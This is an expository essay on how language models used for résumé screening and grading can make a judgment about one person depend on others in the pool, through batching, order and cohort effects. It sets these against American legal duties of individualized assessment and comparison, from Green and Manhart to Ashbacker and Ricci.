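# Individualized assessment and comparative ranking when language models judge people

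## How a judgment about one person can depend on other people

Individualized assessment and comparative ranking are two ways to reach a decision about a person. An individualized assessment rests on the facts about that person, who gets a chance to add to or correct them. A comparative ranking orders people against one another, so each person's place depends on who else is in the pool (everyone an institution is considering for the same decision or set of places). A driving examiner can pass every learner who turns up on a given morning, but the jury of a piano competition with one first prize can award it to only one pianist, however well the others play.

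Institutions now use large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for part of this work. Nobody seems to have a good count of how many do. Education Week (2026), citing a report by the human resources group Criteria Research, said that nearly a third of recruiters use AI and that some of the most common hiring software matches or ranks candidates. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) repeat a much higher figure, roughly 90 percent of employers, but qualify it with "allegedly". The two figures are hard to compare because the first counts recruiters and the second counts employers, and both include other kinds of AI besides language models.

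### From a résumé to a verdict

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each about three and a half English characters long for Claude. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The text a user submits is the prompt, and the prompt plus the answer so far make up the context. The most text a model can take into account at once is its context window, which Anthropic's *Glossary* compares to a "working memory". A model that scores an applicant in a fresh prompt has no record of the applicants it scored earlier, unless the operator includes them in the prompt.

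Castleman and colleagues used a screening prompt written in ordinary prose. It opens with a standing instruction that tells the model to act as an impartial hiring assistant and not to favour the first candidate merely for appearing first. Two résumés and a job description follow. The prompt then asks for a justification of one or two sentences and a final answer, which must be "first", "second" or "ABSTAIN".

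*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a design in which one component collects and prepares the applications, the employer supplies the job requirements and screening rules, the model returns an assessment, and a recruiter or an automatic rule then acts on it. The model's assessment is therefore separate from the institution's decision. For example, whether a score of 74 gets an applicant an interview depends on a rule that a person wrote.

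The same prompt can also yield different verdicts on different days. The software normally draws the next token at random according to the computed probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may give different outputs even then. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to servers processing many customers' requests together. The number of requests at a given moment affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which slightly changes the sums. Users of some models cannot choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, a request that sets the temperature to anything other than the default produces an error.

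This variation would occur even if an applicant were alone in the prompt, so it isn't evidence that the score depends on the other applicants. To show that they changed a score, one first has to know how much it varies on its own, which is why Roy and colleagues ran every résumé 20 times at temperature zero.

### What the model is asked for

Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for the judgment in six forms.

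| Form of verdict | Applicants to judge | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | one | "shortlist" or "reject" |
| Grade | one | a category from 1 to 5 |
| Score | one | a number from 0 to 100 |
| Rubric | one | "present", "absent" or "unclear" for each qualification |
| Choice between two | two | the stronger candidate, or a tie |
| Ranking | several (four in this study) | an order from strongest to weakest |

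Search engine researchers face the same choice when they sort documents by relevance, and they have names for these arrangements. *JointRank* (2025) gives the usual definitions. Pointwise judgment assesses one item at a time, as in the first four rows of the table. Pairwise judgment compares two items, and listwise judgment orders several at once.

A score carries more information than a pass-or-fail verdict. For a software engineering job, one of the models, MiniMax-M3, gave a résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three desirable ones. When asked for pass or fail, the same model shortlisted every version every time. But the score that amounts to a pass varies between models. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off at which each model's scores best matched its own pass-or-fail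 verdicts, and found 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the remaining two. A score of 60 therefore suggests a pass from two of the models and a fail from the other two, and a pass mark means little until the employer has settled on a model and a prompt.

Scores given one at a time also tend to cluster. *You're Hired* (2026), in which the "candidates" are AI models applying for a task, reports that all ten candidates in one pool received 9 or 9.5 out of 10 although their answers visibly differed in quality. Some designers try to prevent this through the wording of the prompt. The résumé-scoring prompt in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) includes the instruction "Use the full range and be precise", and the spread of scores changed when the test was rerun without that line.

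### Two selection rules

In threshold selection, everyone who meets a fixed standard passes, however many people that is. In top-k selection, an institution with k places takes the k highest-ranked people, whatever their absolute level.

Top-k selection needs an order, whereas a threshold needs only a pointwise verdict on each person. The order can come from sorting scores, from a listwise ranking, or from a series of pairwise choices (five applicants make ten pairs). Pairwise choices can run in a circle, with X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which leaves no one ranked first. Castleman and colleagues argue that a model which judges pairs validly will not produce such circles. But their definition of a valid choice covers only pairs in which the two résumés are equal or one has all the relevant qualifications of the other and more. Most hard choices, such as between a better degree and longer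 experience, fall outside this definition, so circles could still occur among them.

### Five applicants

Suppose an employer has a model score five applicants, one prompt each. The pass mark is 70 and there are two places.

| Applicant | Score | Against the pass mark | Two places | Two places after A withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | passes | gets a place | – |
| B | 78 | passes | gets a place | gets a place |
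| C | 74 | passes | no place | gets a place |
| D | 71 | passes | no place | no place |
| E | 60 | fails | no place | no place |

C passes the threshold but ranks too low to get a place. When A accepts a job elsewhere, C gets a place, even though her résumé and score are the same. The two rules can also give different results at the bottom of the table. If D and E had been the only applicants, top-k selection without a pass mark would have given E a place with a score of 60, which is below the threshold.

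Now suppose that, to save money, the employer puts all five résumés into a single prompt and asks for a separate score for each, a practice known as batching. The question is still pointwise, but C's résumé now appears beside two stronger ones, and the model gives her 68, which is below the pass mark. The other four scores stay the same. If the employer had promised an interview to everyone who reached 70, with no limit on numbers, C would miss out because she was compared with the other applicants, even though she was not competing with them. She also does worse when places are limited, because when A withdraws, the free place goes to D, who scored 71.

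The 68 is invented, but real verdicts do change in this way. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-4B, grade a student's one-sentence answer to a biology question, which a human grader had marked correct. When the prompt contained only that answer, the model graded it correct, with a probability of 0.97. In one random batch of 25 answers, the model graded it only partly correct, with a probability that rounded to 1.00. It graded the answer partly correct in a second batch and correct in a third. Changing the batch could change the verdict, but rewording the instruction or renaming the labels on the answers did not.

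This happens because, when the model generates its verdict on the twelfth answer, the context already holds the other 24 answers and the model's eleven earlier verdicts. All of this text can affect the probabilities of the next token, and nothing in the model's design confines the calculation to the twelfth answer. Batching implicitly relies on the verdict on an item being the same whatever else is in the prompt and wherever the item appears. Xie and Alanwar call this property separability.

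People batch anyway because it saves money. The instructions go in once instead of 25 times, and in a study of text labelling that Xie and Alanwar cite, batching cut token costs by more than 80 percent and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Claude Opus 5's context window of a million tokens also has room for several hundred applicants, at roughly a thousand tokens per résumé.

### Four ways the pool can enter

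C could receive the same rejection letter for four quite different reasons.

If there are too few places, her score stays at 74, and whether she gets a place depends only on the number of places and how many people rank above her. A's withdrawal therefore helps her, while E's makes no difference because E ranks below her.

A score may be defined by the group. A norm-referenced score, such as a percentile, reports a person's position in a group but not the level the person reached. Suppose the employer drops the mark of 70 and passes everyone who scores above the average of the pool. The average of the five scores is 73, so C passes with 74. If E, the weakest applicant, withdraws, the average of the remaining four rises to 76.25 and C fails, even though places are unlimited and nobody stronger has arrived. If every score were fixed and the only constraint were a shortage of places, a weaker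 applicant's withdrawal could not make C fail.

A verdict on one person may change because of the order in which people are listed. In an order effect, only the person's position in the list causes the change. For example, a model might judge candidate C differently when C is third of five résumés than when C is last, even though the résumés and instructions are the same. The direction of the effect varies. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found an advantage for the first-listed candidate as large as any demographic effect they measured.

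A cohort effect is a change in the verdict on a person, or in the choice between two people, caused by which others the model sees with them. C's fall from 74 to 68 is a cohort effect, provided her position in the list did not cause it. The three batches in Xie and Alanwar's example differed in the neighbouring answers, their order and the position of the student's own answer, so the example alone cannot show which of these caused the difference. Separating the effect of the cohort from that of position takes a further experiment that holds one fixed while changing the other.

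One procedure can involve several of these kinds of dependence at once. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), researchers had a model score freelancers one by one and then rank them in random groups of three, reasoning that many real recruitment decisions are relative. A freelancer may come second because of which two others were drawn into her group, the order of the profiles, or the influence of the other two profiles on how the model weighed hers. If the client has only one job to offer, scarcity also affects whether she gets it.

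The institution chooses the first two forms of dependence. It decides how many places to offer and whether to grade against the group, and it can announce the decision, give reasons for it and hear objections. Usually nobody makes such a decision about the order of the files or which files share a batch. The order may come from the time of upload or the way a database sorts surnames, and the make-up of a batch may come from a setting that an engineer picked to keep costs down. The manager who signs the rejection may not know about the ordering or the batches.

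Some designers do want the model to compare candidates. After the bunched scores of 9 and 9.5, *You're Hired* had its model score up to ten candidates again side by side, with an instruction to differentiate between them. Castleman and colleagues also deliberately put two applicants into one prompt, but they wanted to avoid the order effect, so their prompt includes the warning about the first candidate.

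Whether an institution chose to make C's result depend on other people does not settle whether C has a legitimate complaint. An institution can choose a rule that wrongs people, and an accident of file order might be no worse than the lotteries some institutions openly use to break ties. The law requires individual assessment for some decisions and comparison of applicants for others. All four of C's possible rejections raise the question of when an institution may let its decision about one person depend on who else it happens to be judging.

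## What a legal duty of individualized assessment requires

Suppose that C, whose score fell from 74 to 68 when an employer put her résumé into a prompt beside stronger ones, complains that the employer did not assess her as an individual. She might mean that it judged her by the average of a group she belongs to, that it applied a rule without hearing why she should be an exception, or that it compared her with her rivals when it should have looked only at her. American law has duties of individual assessment in several fields, but legislators and judges aimed most of them at group averages and at rules without exceptions. These duties mostly do not cover comparison with rivals, which is C's actual problem.

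### Rules without exceptions

In 1970 Buck Green, a Black man, applied for a clerk's job at the Missouri Pacific Railroad in St. Louis. He had served a prison sentence for refusing to be drafted, and the railroad rejected every applicant convicted of anything worse than a minor traffic offence. Green sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That list does not include criminal records, but Title VII also covers disparate impact. This means an employer can be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately screens out a protected group, unless the employer shows that the policy is job related and consistent with business necessity.

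In *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* (1975), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled for Green. The court said it could not conceive of a business necessity that would put every convicted person "in the permanent ranks of the unemployed". The case is the source of three factors for deciding whether an exclusion is justified: the nature and gravity of the offence, the time since the offence or the end of the sentence, and the nature of the job.

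These factors narrow a rule but don't necessarily require anyone to consider the individual. An employer could take account of all three by barring people with theft convictions from the last five years from handling cash, and then apply the bar mechanically. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, therefore recommended a further step in its *Enforcement Guidance on the Consideration of Arrest and Conviction Records* (2012). The employer tells the person that a conviction has screened them out, gives them a chance to show that the exclusion should not apply in their circumstances, and considers whether what they send in warrants an exception. The EEOC calls this exchange "individualized assessment." Its example of a policy that fails is an online application form that closes as soon as someone answers yes to a question about convictions.

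Even so, the EEOC accepted that Title VII does not require the exchange in every case, and that a sufficiently narrow screen may be lawful without it. Courts have let broader rules stand. Philadelphia's transit authority, SEPTA, dismissed Douglas El, a 55-year-old trainee driver on its service for disabled passengers, after learning that he had a murder conviction from a gang fight at age 15. Its policy excluded anyone ever convicted of a violent crime. The Third Circuit had reservations about the policy but ruled for SEPTA in 2007, because El had not answered its experts' evidence on reoffending. The judges added that he might have reached a jury if an expert had testified that a former offender eventually becomes no more likely to offend than the average person. El's best argument, then, was that the rule was inaccurate about people with old convictions, rather than that he himself was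 safe.

The guidance now has little force of its own. Congress never gave the EEOC power to make binding substantive rules under Title VII, and in 2019 the Fifth Circuit, in a suit brought by Texas, barred the agency from treating the guidance as binding. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcement of disparate-impact law. The guidance was still on the agency's website in July 2026 with no notice of withdrawal. By then the agency had dropped other guidance, on harassment in January (Associated Press, *Workplace rights agency scraps anti-harassment guidance, citing Trump's orders*, 2026) and on affirmative action in June (Paretti and Goldstein, *EEOC Rescinds Guidance on Permissible Affirmative Action*, 2026). Rejected applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII itself in 1991. For employers, the guidance is best read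 as advice on how to prepare for such a suit.

The law on the death penalty has the strictest ban on rules without exceptions. North Carolina made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). According to the lead opinion, the law wrongly treated defendants as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". Ohio let judges weigh mitigating facts, but only those on a short list. Sandra Lockett had driven the getaway car for a robbery in which an accomplice killed a man, and her youth and minor part in the killing were not on the list. The Court overturned her death sentence in *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), holding that the sentencer must be free to consider anything about the defendant's character, record or offence that the defence offers as a reason for a lesser sentence.

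*Lockett* requires much more than the *Green* factors do, because nobody may decide in advance which facts can count in the defendant's favour. But it covers very few people. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Court refused to extend the requirement to an adult given a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing cocaine.

### Group averages

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required women to pay almost 15 percent more into its pension fund than men earning the same salary, because women live longer on average and so draw more pension. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that the average was true but still held that the department had violated Title VII. Title VII concerns fairness to individuals, and many women die younger than the average man, so even a true generalization about women as a class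 could not justify charging more to a woman to whom it did not apply.

*Manhart* forbids averaging by sex (and, on the same reasoning, by the other traits in Title VII), but it does not forbid averaging itself. The department had to charge men and women alike, which means charging everyone according to the average of a larger group. It did not have to estimate how long each woman would live. The Court remarked that group insurance commonly treats different classes of risk as though they were the same.

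Disability law comes closer to requiring employers to assess the individual. Gene Arline taught elementary school in Nassau County, Florida, until the school board dismissed her in 1979 after repeated relapses of tuberculosis. She sued under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which protects disabled people who are "otherwise qualified" for the job. In *School Board of Nassau County v. Arline* (1987), the Supreme Court held that deciding whether she was qualified would in most cases take an individualized inquiry, not just a diagnosis or fear of contagion. The inquiry would need medical findings on how the disease spreads, how long the carrier stays infectious, how serious the harm could be, and how likely transmission is. The trial court would then have to decide whether the employer could reasonably accommodate her.

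Congress carried the idea into the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA). An employer may reject someone as a "direct threat" only if that person poses a significant risk to health or safety that reasonable accommodation cannot eliminate. The EEOC's regulations require an assessment of the person's "present ability to safely perform the essential functions of the job", based on current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. If an applicant has epilepsy, for example, the employer would have to find out about that person's seizures, medication and duties. It could not refuse every applicant with epilepsy because drivers with epilepsy have more accidents on average.

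The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more accepting of averages in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges arising from a drive-by shooting. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from data on other offenders, which rated him high risk. Loomis argued that a sentence influenced by such a score was not individualized. The court rejected this argument, holding that a judge may consider the score if it is not the determinative factor and the judge has independent reasons for the sentence. It also required reports containing the scores to carry written warnings, including that the scores are based on group data and can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

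So under *Loomis* the score can be entirely statistical, as long as the judge's reasoning as a whole is individual. This protection seems fragile because it depends on the judge knowing how much the score influenced the decision, and a judge who reads "high risk" before deciding on a sentence may be unable to tell.

### Comparison with rivals

*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) might look like the case for C, because the employer defended four people's failure by pointing to other people's success. A Connecticut state agency required candidates for permanent supervisor posts to pass a written exam. Of the 329 people who took it, 48 identified themselves as Black and 259 as white. About 54 percent of the Black candidates passed, roughly 68 percent of the white pass rate. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees, who had already done the job provisionally for almost two years, failed and were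 excluded from further consideration. The agency then chose from those who had passed, promoting 22.9 percent of the 48 Black candidates and 13.5 percent of the 259 white candidates.

The agency argued that this overall result was a complete defence. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Title VII protects "any individual", so an employer that excludes someone with a discriminatory test cannot defend itself by showing that it promoted others of her race. But the majority said the four were entitled to a chance "to compete equally with white workers" on job-related criteria. An employer that ranks its candidates on a valid test does not infringe that right.

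Other people's results also determined whether the four had a case. Justice Powell pointed out in dissent that plaintiffs prove disparate impact with group statistics. Under the federal guidelines, a pass rate below 80 percent of the most successful group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If only 65 percent of the white candidates had passed, instead of about 80 percent, the Black pass rate would have been 83 percent of theirs, and the same four people with the same marks would have fallen outside that guideline. The pass mark also depended on the candidates' scores. The agency set it at 65, apparently because the Black candidates' average was 6.7 points below the white candidates'.

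*Green* and *Arline* also let employers choose among competing applicants. A railroad with one vacancy may decide that an applicant's old conviction is irrelevant and still hire a better clerk. These doctrines limit the use of one fact, a criminal record in *Green* and an illness in *Arline*, as a reason for rejection.

California has made that limit stricter by fixing the order of steps in hiring. Under the California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), most employers may not look into an applicant's criminal history until they have made a conditional offer. By then, the employer has already chosen that applicant over the others. To withdraw the offer because of a conviction, the employer must find that the applicant's history has "a direct and adverse relationship with the specific duties of the job".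 An employer that withdraws it merely because the runner-up has a clean record has not made that finding. Similarly, an employer may withdraw a conditional offer after a medical examination only if the applicant cannot perform the essential duties, with or without accommodation, or would endanger someone.

An employer with one vacancy can use top-k selection for skill and experience, but it must use threshold selection for convictions and health. This does bar comparing an applicant with rivals, but only on those two matters.

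American courts disagree about whether the ADA can also bar an employer from choosing the best-qualified applicant. When a disability prevents an employee from continuing in her job, moving her to a vacant post can be a reasonable accommodation under the Act. The Eighth Circuit held in *Huber v. Wal-Mart* (2007) that the employer may still give the post to a better-qualified applicant. The Seventh Circuit held in *EEOC v. United Airlines* (2012) that the disabled employee should ordinarily get the post if she is qualified for it, even if other applicants are better qualified, unless appointing her would cause the employer undue hardship.

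Criminal defendants do not compete for a limited number of places, but courts may still compare them. In *Pulley v. Harris* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require a state court to compare a death sentence with the sentences in similar cases, though states may choose to require it. COMPAS also ranks a defendant against a reference group, and the court in *Loomis* warned about this but did not prohibit it.

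| Duty | Group average | Rule without exceptions | Comparison with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII on convictions (*Green*) | allowed if evidence ties it to the job | allowed if narrow enough | allowed |
| Direct threat (*Arline*, ADA) | not enough alone | generally forbidden | allowed in hiring; courts split on reassignment |
| Title VII on sex (*Manhart*) | forbidden by sex | allowed if the same for both sexes | allowed |
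| Title VII on tests (*Teal*) | used to prove the claim | allowed if job related | allowed on job-related criteria |
| Death sentences (*Woodson*, *Lockett*) | cannot shut out facts about the defendant | forbidden | neither required nor forbidden |
| Risk scores at sentencing (*Loomis*) | allowed if not decisive | not at issue | no rivals |
| California on convictions, after an offer | not enough alone | forbidden, unless another law requires the exclusion | not a ground for withdrawal |

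### Whether a model's output can count

Under California's employment regulations, the use of an automated-decision system "does not constitute an individualized assessment" without "additional process or actions". The definition of such a system covers any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a human make one, so it includes a language model that scores résumés. Digital Policy Alert's *California Civil Rights Council Order on Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* lists the rules as in force since 1 October 2025.

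The sentence applies much more narrowly than it appears to when quoted alone. It is in the part on testing people with disabilities, after a provision that employers may need to use alternate tests or individualized assessments where modifying a test would be inappropriate. The Council's earlier draft, the *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2024), put an almost identical sentence in the part on criminal records. The California Civil Rights Council (2024) said the aim was to affirm that a system alone does not replace the individualized assessment of an applicant's criminal history. The final text omits the criminal-records sentence, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2025) noted.

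Before rejecting someone because of a conviction, an employer must still make what the California Civil Rights Council calls "a reasoned, evidence-based determination" about this applicant and this job. The employer must then send written notice that identifies the conviction, allow at least five business days for a reply, allow five more if the applicant disputes the record and is gathering evidence, reconsider in light of any response, and give written notice of the final decision. A model's score alone meets none of these requirements, but a more elaborate system might come close if it considered the offence, the dates, the duties and any evidence of rehabilitation, wrote out its reasons, and ran again after the applicant replied. The criminal-records provisions do not expressly require a human to make the determination, so whether such a system would suffice is an open question. The rules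 also do not define "additional process or actions" in the disability provision. A recruiter's clicking "approve" on every score is an action, but it would be odd to treat the score as an individualized assessment for that reason.

One provision covers union hiring halls and labour contractors, which keep lists of available workers. If a hall has considered a worker's conviction and let him onto its list, it may not later remove him for the same conviction unless something material has changed, such as the job's duties, the law, or the data on that kind of conviction. The small model that Xie and Alanwar tested gave one biology answer different grades in different batches. If a hiring hall's model did the same with a worker's record, the hall would have no material change to justify removing him.

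For a direct-threat assessment, the model would need current medical evidence about the person, a description of the job's essential duties, and a list of possible accommodations. A résumé normally contains none of these. An employer in California also cannot collect the medical evidence during screening, because the state prohibits medical examinations and inquiries before an offer, including those in the form of an automated puzzle or game likely to elicit information about a disability. A model that screens résumés therefore cannot make this assessment, however capable it is, though one that advised a doctor after the offer could contribute to it.

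To comply with *Manhart*, a model must not treat a person differently because of sex. An employer can test for this by changing only the indications of sex in a file and checking whether the verdict changes, after allowing for normal variation between runs. A model could pass this test and still rate C lower because of the other résumés in the prompt, since that effect does not depend on her sex.

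Under *Teal*, every stage at which the model excludes people matters. If it rejects half the applicants before a recruiter sees them, a diverse final shortlist does not excuse unequal pass rates at that first stage. Where pass rates are unequal, the employer has to show that the score measures something the job requires. Batching could matter here, because a score is harder to defend as a measure of C's skills if it drops by six points when someone else's résumé appears beside hers. A lawyer could make this argument, but it is not a settled rule. It is also available only where pass rates differ between protected groups, so C has no disparate-impact claim if batching harms all groups equally.

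The *Lockett* standard would be the hardest for a model to meet. The rubric that Roy and colleagues tested is a checklist of qualifications with no line for an unanticipated fact, which is the defect the Court found in Ohio's list. A model that reads free text can at least take in such a fact, but it is difficult to tell from the outside whether the model gave it any weight, and the model's written explanation may not settle the question. *Loomis* sets a lower standard for the software but requires the judge to be able to justify the sentence without the score.

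### Other people's data

A serious objection to all of these duties is that every prediction about a person relies on data about other people. The doctors who assessed Arline's infectiousness knew about tuberculosis from earlier patients. A judge who thinks that a defendant's steady job makes reoffending less likely is generalizing from other defendants with steady jobs. If that is right, an "individualized" prediction is only a prediction based on a smaller group, and a ban on judging people by groups would rule out prediction altogether.

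Employers have a practical version of the same objection. In *The Consideration of Arrest and Conviction Records in Employment Decisions*, Connor and White (2013), two law-firm partners who argue that the guidance is too broad, cite criminological research for the claim that nothing predicts future crime better than past crime. They add that ignoring past crime can be expensive. A Florida furniture company hired a delivery man without checking his history of violence. Weeks after a delivery, he went back to the customer's apartment and attacked her with a knife, and an appeals court upheld a verdict of almost $2 million against the company.

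Courts and the EEOC accept most of the objection and allow statistical evidence about groups. One of the four factors in *Arline* is the probability of transmission, which no one could estimate from a single patient. The EEOC treats studies of how the risk of reoffending declines over time as relevant evidence, and accepts that an employer may defend a screen by validating it statistically. The Third Circuit practically invited El to offer his own statistics. These duties restrict how an institution uses the data. *Manhart* excludes certain traits from the calculation even when they predict accurately. *Arline* requires the employer to find out what distinguishes this person from others with the same diagnosis, and *Lockett* lets the defendant decide which distinguishing facts to raise.

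Notice and a chance to respond also let applicants correct errors in the file, which better statistics cannot do. The EEOC cited a 2006 Justice Department study which found that only half the arrest records in the FBI's national index showed how the case had ended. Even a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong about an applicant if the record in its prompt belongs to someone with the same name or omits an acquittal, and the applicant is often the only person who knows of the error. The need to correct such errors seems a stronger reply than the claim that individualized assessment avoids generalization. An employer who receives an applicant's certificate from a rehabilitation programme still has to interpret it in the light of what other people with such certificates went on to do. Philosophers disagree about whether treating someone as an individual can mean anything more than that.

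The objection is much less help to an employer whose model gives C a lower score because of the other résumés in the prompt. Data about past employees can improve an estimate of how well C would do the job, and that estimate doesn't depend on who else applies that week. A's résumé lets the employer compare C with A. It might help a model use its scale sensibly, but it adds no fact about C. An employer that has promised an interview to everyone who scores at least 70 has no use for the comparison.

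## When the law requires applicants to be compared

When an employer has one job and two suitable applicants, the one who is rejected may complain that nobody compared her with the one who was hired, which is the opposite of C's complaint. American broadcasting law recognized this kind of complaint in the 1940s, because two nearby radio stations on the same frequency interfere with each other.

### One frequency, two stations

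In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio stations, for permission to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, at 1230 kilocycles. In May the Ashbacker Radio Corporation applied to move its station in nearby Muskegon to the same frequency. The FCC found that the two stations would cause "intolerable interference", so it could grant only one application. In June it granted Fetzer's without a hearing and, on the same day, ordered a hearing on Ashbacker's.

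In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled that when two genuine applications exclude each other, the agency must hear both before it grants either. The statute let the FCC grant a licence without a hearing but gave every applicant a right to one before a refusal. The FCC had licensed Fetzer to use the frequency Ashbacker wanted, and Ashbacker was still going to get its hearing. The Court held that the right to a hearing had nonetheless become "an empty thing". One issue for the hearing was how far Ashbacker's signal would interfere with Fetzer's, which the FCC had already decided. Ashbacker would also in effect have to get a licensed competitor removed, which is much harder than competing for a free frequency.

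Justice Frankfurter dissented, presuming that the FCC had examined both applications carefully and found Fetzer's clearly better for the public. Congress created licences to serve listeners, and it had left the procedure to the agency. He may have been right that the FCC compared the two files, but any comparison took place in private, and Ashbacker had no chance to argue about it until after losing.

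When only one applicant can win, a hearing on her own merits is worth little once someone else has been chosen. An institution can therefore owe an individual a comparison with the other applicants when there isn't enough for everyone. In *Ashbacker*, Fetzer's licence mattered to Ashbacker only because the two stations could not both operate.

The principle has limits. The Court based the right on a statute, not on the Constitution, and declined to say whether Congress's policy was wise. No such statute binds a café owner, who can hire the first competent barista who walks in and ignore later applications. The Court also noted that the FCC had no deadline for rival applications, which suggests that an agency could set one to close the pool. In *United States v. Storer Broadcasting* (1956), the Court let the FCC refuse, without a full hearing, applicants who already owned the maximum number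 of stations. An agency may therefore apply a threshold first and compare only the applicants who pass it. Congress can also replace comparison altogether, as it did in 1997 when it told the FCC to auction most commercial broadcasting licences.

### Qualified and better qualified

In *Johnston Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1949), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained how comparing applicants differs from testing whether each is qualified. Johnston Broadcasting and Thomas Beach had applied for the same frequency in Birmingham, Alabama. The Commission found both qualified and chose Beach. The court wrote that there are fixed essentials for qualification, but none for choosing between two qualified applicants. For example, living in the area might not be required for a licence, yet it could decide between two otherwise equal applicants.

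The court set out six requirements for a valid comparative decision. Four, such as stating reasons and supporting findings with substantial evidence, apply to any FCC decision. The other two are specific to comparison. The agency must make a finding on every substantial difference that the evidence indicates and a party relies on, and it must weigh all those differences together instead of picking out a few. It need not search for differences that neither party has raised, since rivals with a lot at stake can be trusted to point out each other's weaknesses.

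Johnston and Beach argued about five differences. The FCC found little difference between them in residence (one had lived in Birmingham since 1911, the other since 1920), broadcasting experience, or personal involvement in running the station. It preferred Beach's programme plans, which gave more attention to local issues, and his proposed staff. The court accepted these findings but set the decision aside because Beach had sworn to his application about five weeks before its engineering report existed. The statute required a sworn application, and better programmes could not make up for the lack of one.

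Under *Johnston*, the facts that count in an applicant's favour depend partly on her rival. Thirty-five years in Birmingham would have been a strong point against a newcomer, but it counted for almost nothing against someone who had been there for twenty-six. Such a comparison is hard to make by scoring applicants separately and sorting the totals, because scores of 82 and 78 do not show where the two people differ. A pairwise prompt that asks for reasons, like the one Castleman and colleagues used, comes closer, although one or two sentences of justification would hardly cover five disputed points.

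Sometimes the decisive comparison is between the communities that applicants would serve. In *FCC v. Allentown Broadcasting Corp.* (1955), the Supreme Court let the FCC choose between applicants for stations in two different communities by first asking which community had the greater need. The FCC did not have to find that the applicants were about equally able, so a stronger applicant could lose to a weaker one whose community had the greater need.

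### How much evidence a ranking needs

Employers have no general duty to compare applicants, but most do, and American law has required more of them when they rank people than when they only screen them. This requirement comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal agencies adopted jointly and which also contain the 80 percent rule that mattered in *Teal*. If ranking people by their scores has a greater adverse impact on a racial group or on one sex than a suitable pass mark would, the employer needs evidence that supports the ranking itself. Evidence that supports using the scores as pass or fail may not be enough.

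The promotion exams that led to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) show that ranking candidates by score can have a greater adverse impact than applying a pass mark. In New Haven, Connecticut, 25 of the 43 white firefighters who took the lieutenants' exam passed, as did 6 of the 19 Black firefighters. There were eight vacancies, and the city had to fill each one from the three highest scorers remaining, so only the top ten could be considered for immediate promotion. All ten were white. The pass mark already had an adverse impact, and the ranking then ruled out immediate promotion for all six Black firefighters who had passed. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit.

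To justify a ranking, an employer needs evidence that people with higher scores do the job better, even among those who pass. A reading test might show who can follow a safety manual without showing that someone who scores 90 will be a better lieutenant than someone who scores 80. Evidence about language models has the same gap. Roy and colleagues found that scores fell when a résumé lost required qualifications. That gives some support for using a pass mark, but it does not show that an applicant who scores 78 will do better work than one who scores 74.

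Under the Guidelines, a pass mark should normally reflect the proficiency that employers expect in the workforce, which doesn't depend on who applies. But where an employer ranks applicants on a properly validated test, and people below some higher mark have little or no chance of a job, the higher mark may be appropriate. Strong competition may therefore raise the pass mark, though the employer should consider the adverse impact. Employers should also administer and score tests under standardized conditions. An employer whose model scores one applicant beside 24 strong résumés and another beside 24 weak ones would struggle to show that it had done so.

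The Guidelines may not last much longer. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June that the Guidelines' validation rules were unlawful. It objected, among other things, that one type of validation study had 34 "essential" documentation requirements. In its view, tests are presumed to be job related, and only an irrational or arbitrary practice can create liability. If that is right, an employer needs no more evidence for a ranking than for a pass mark, as long as neither is arbitrary.

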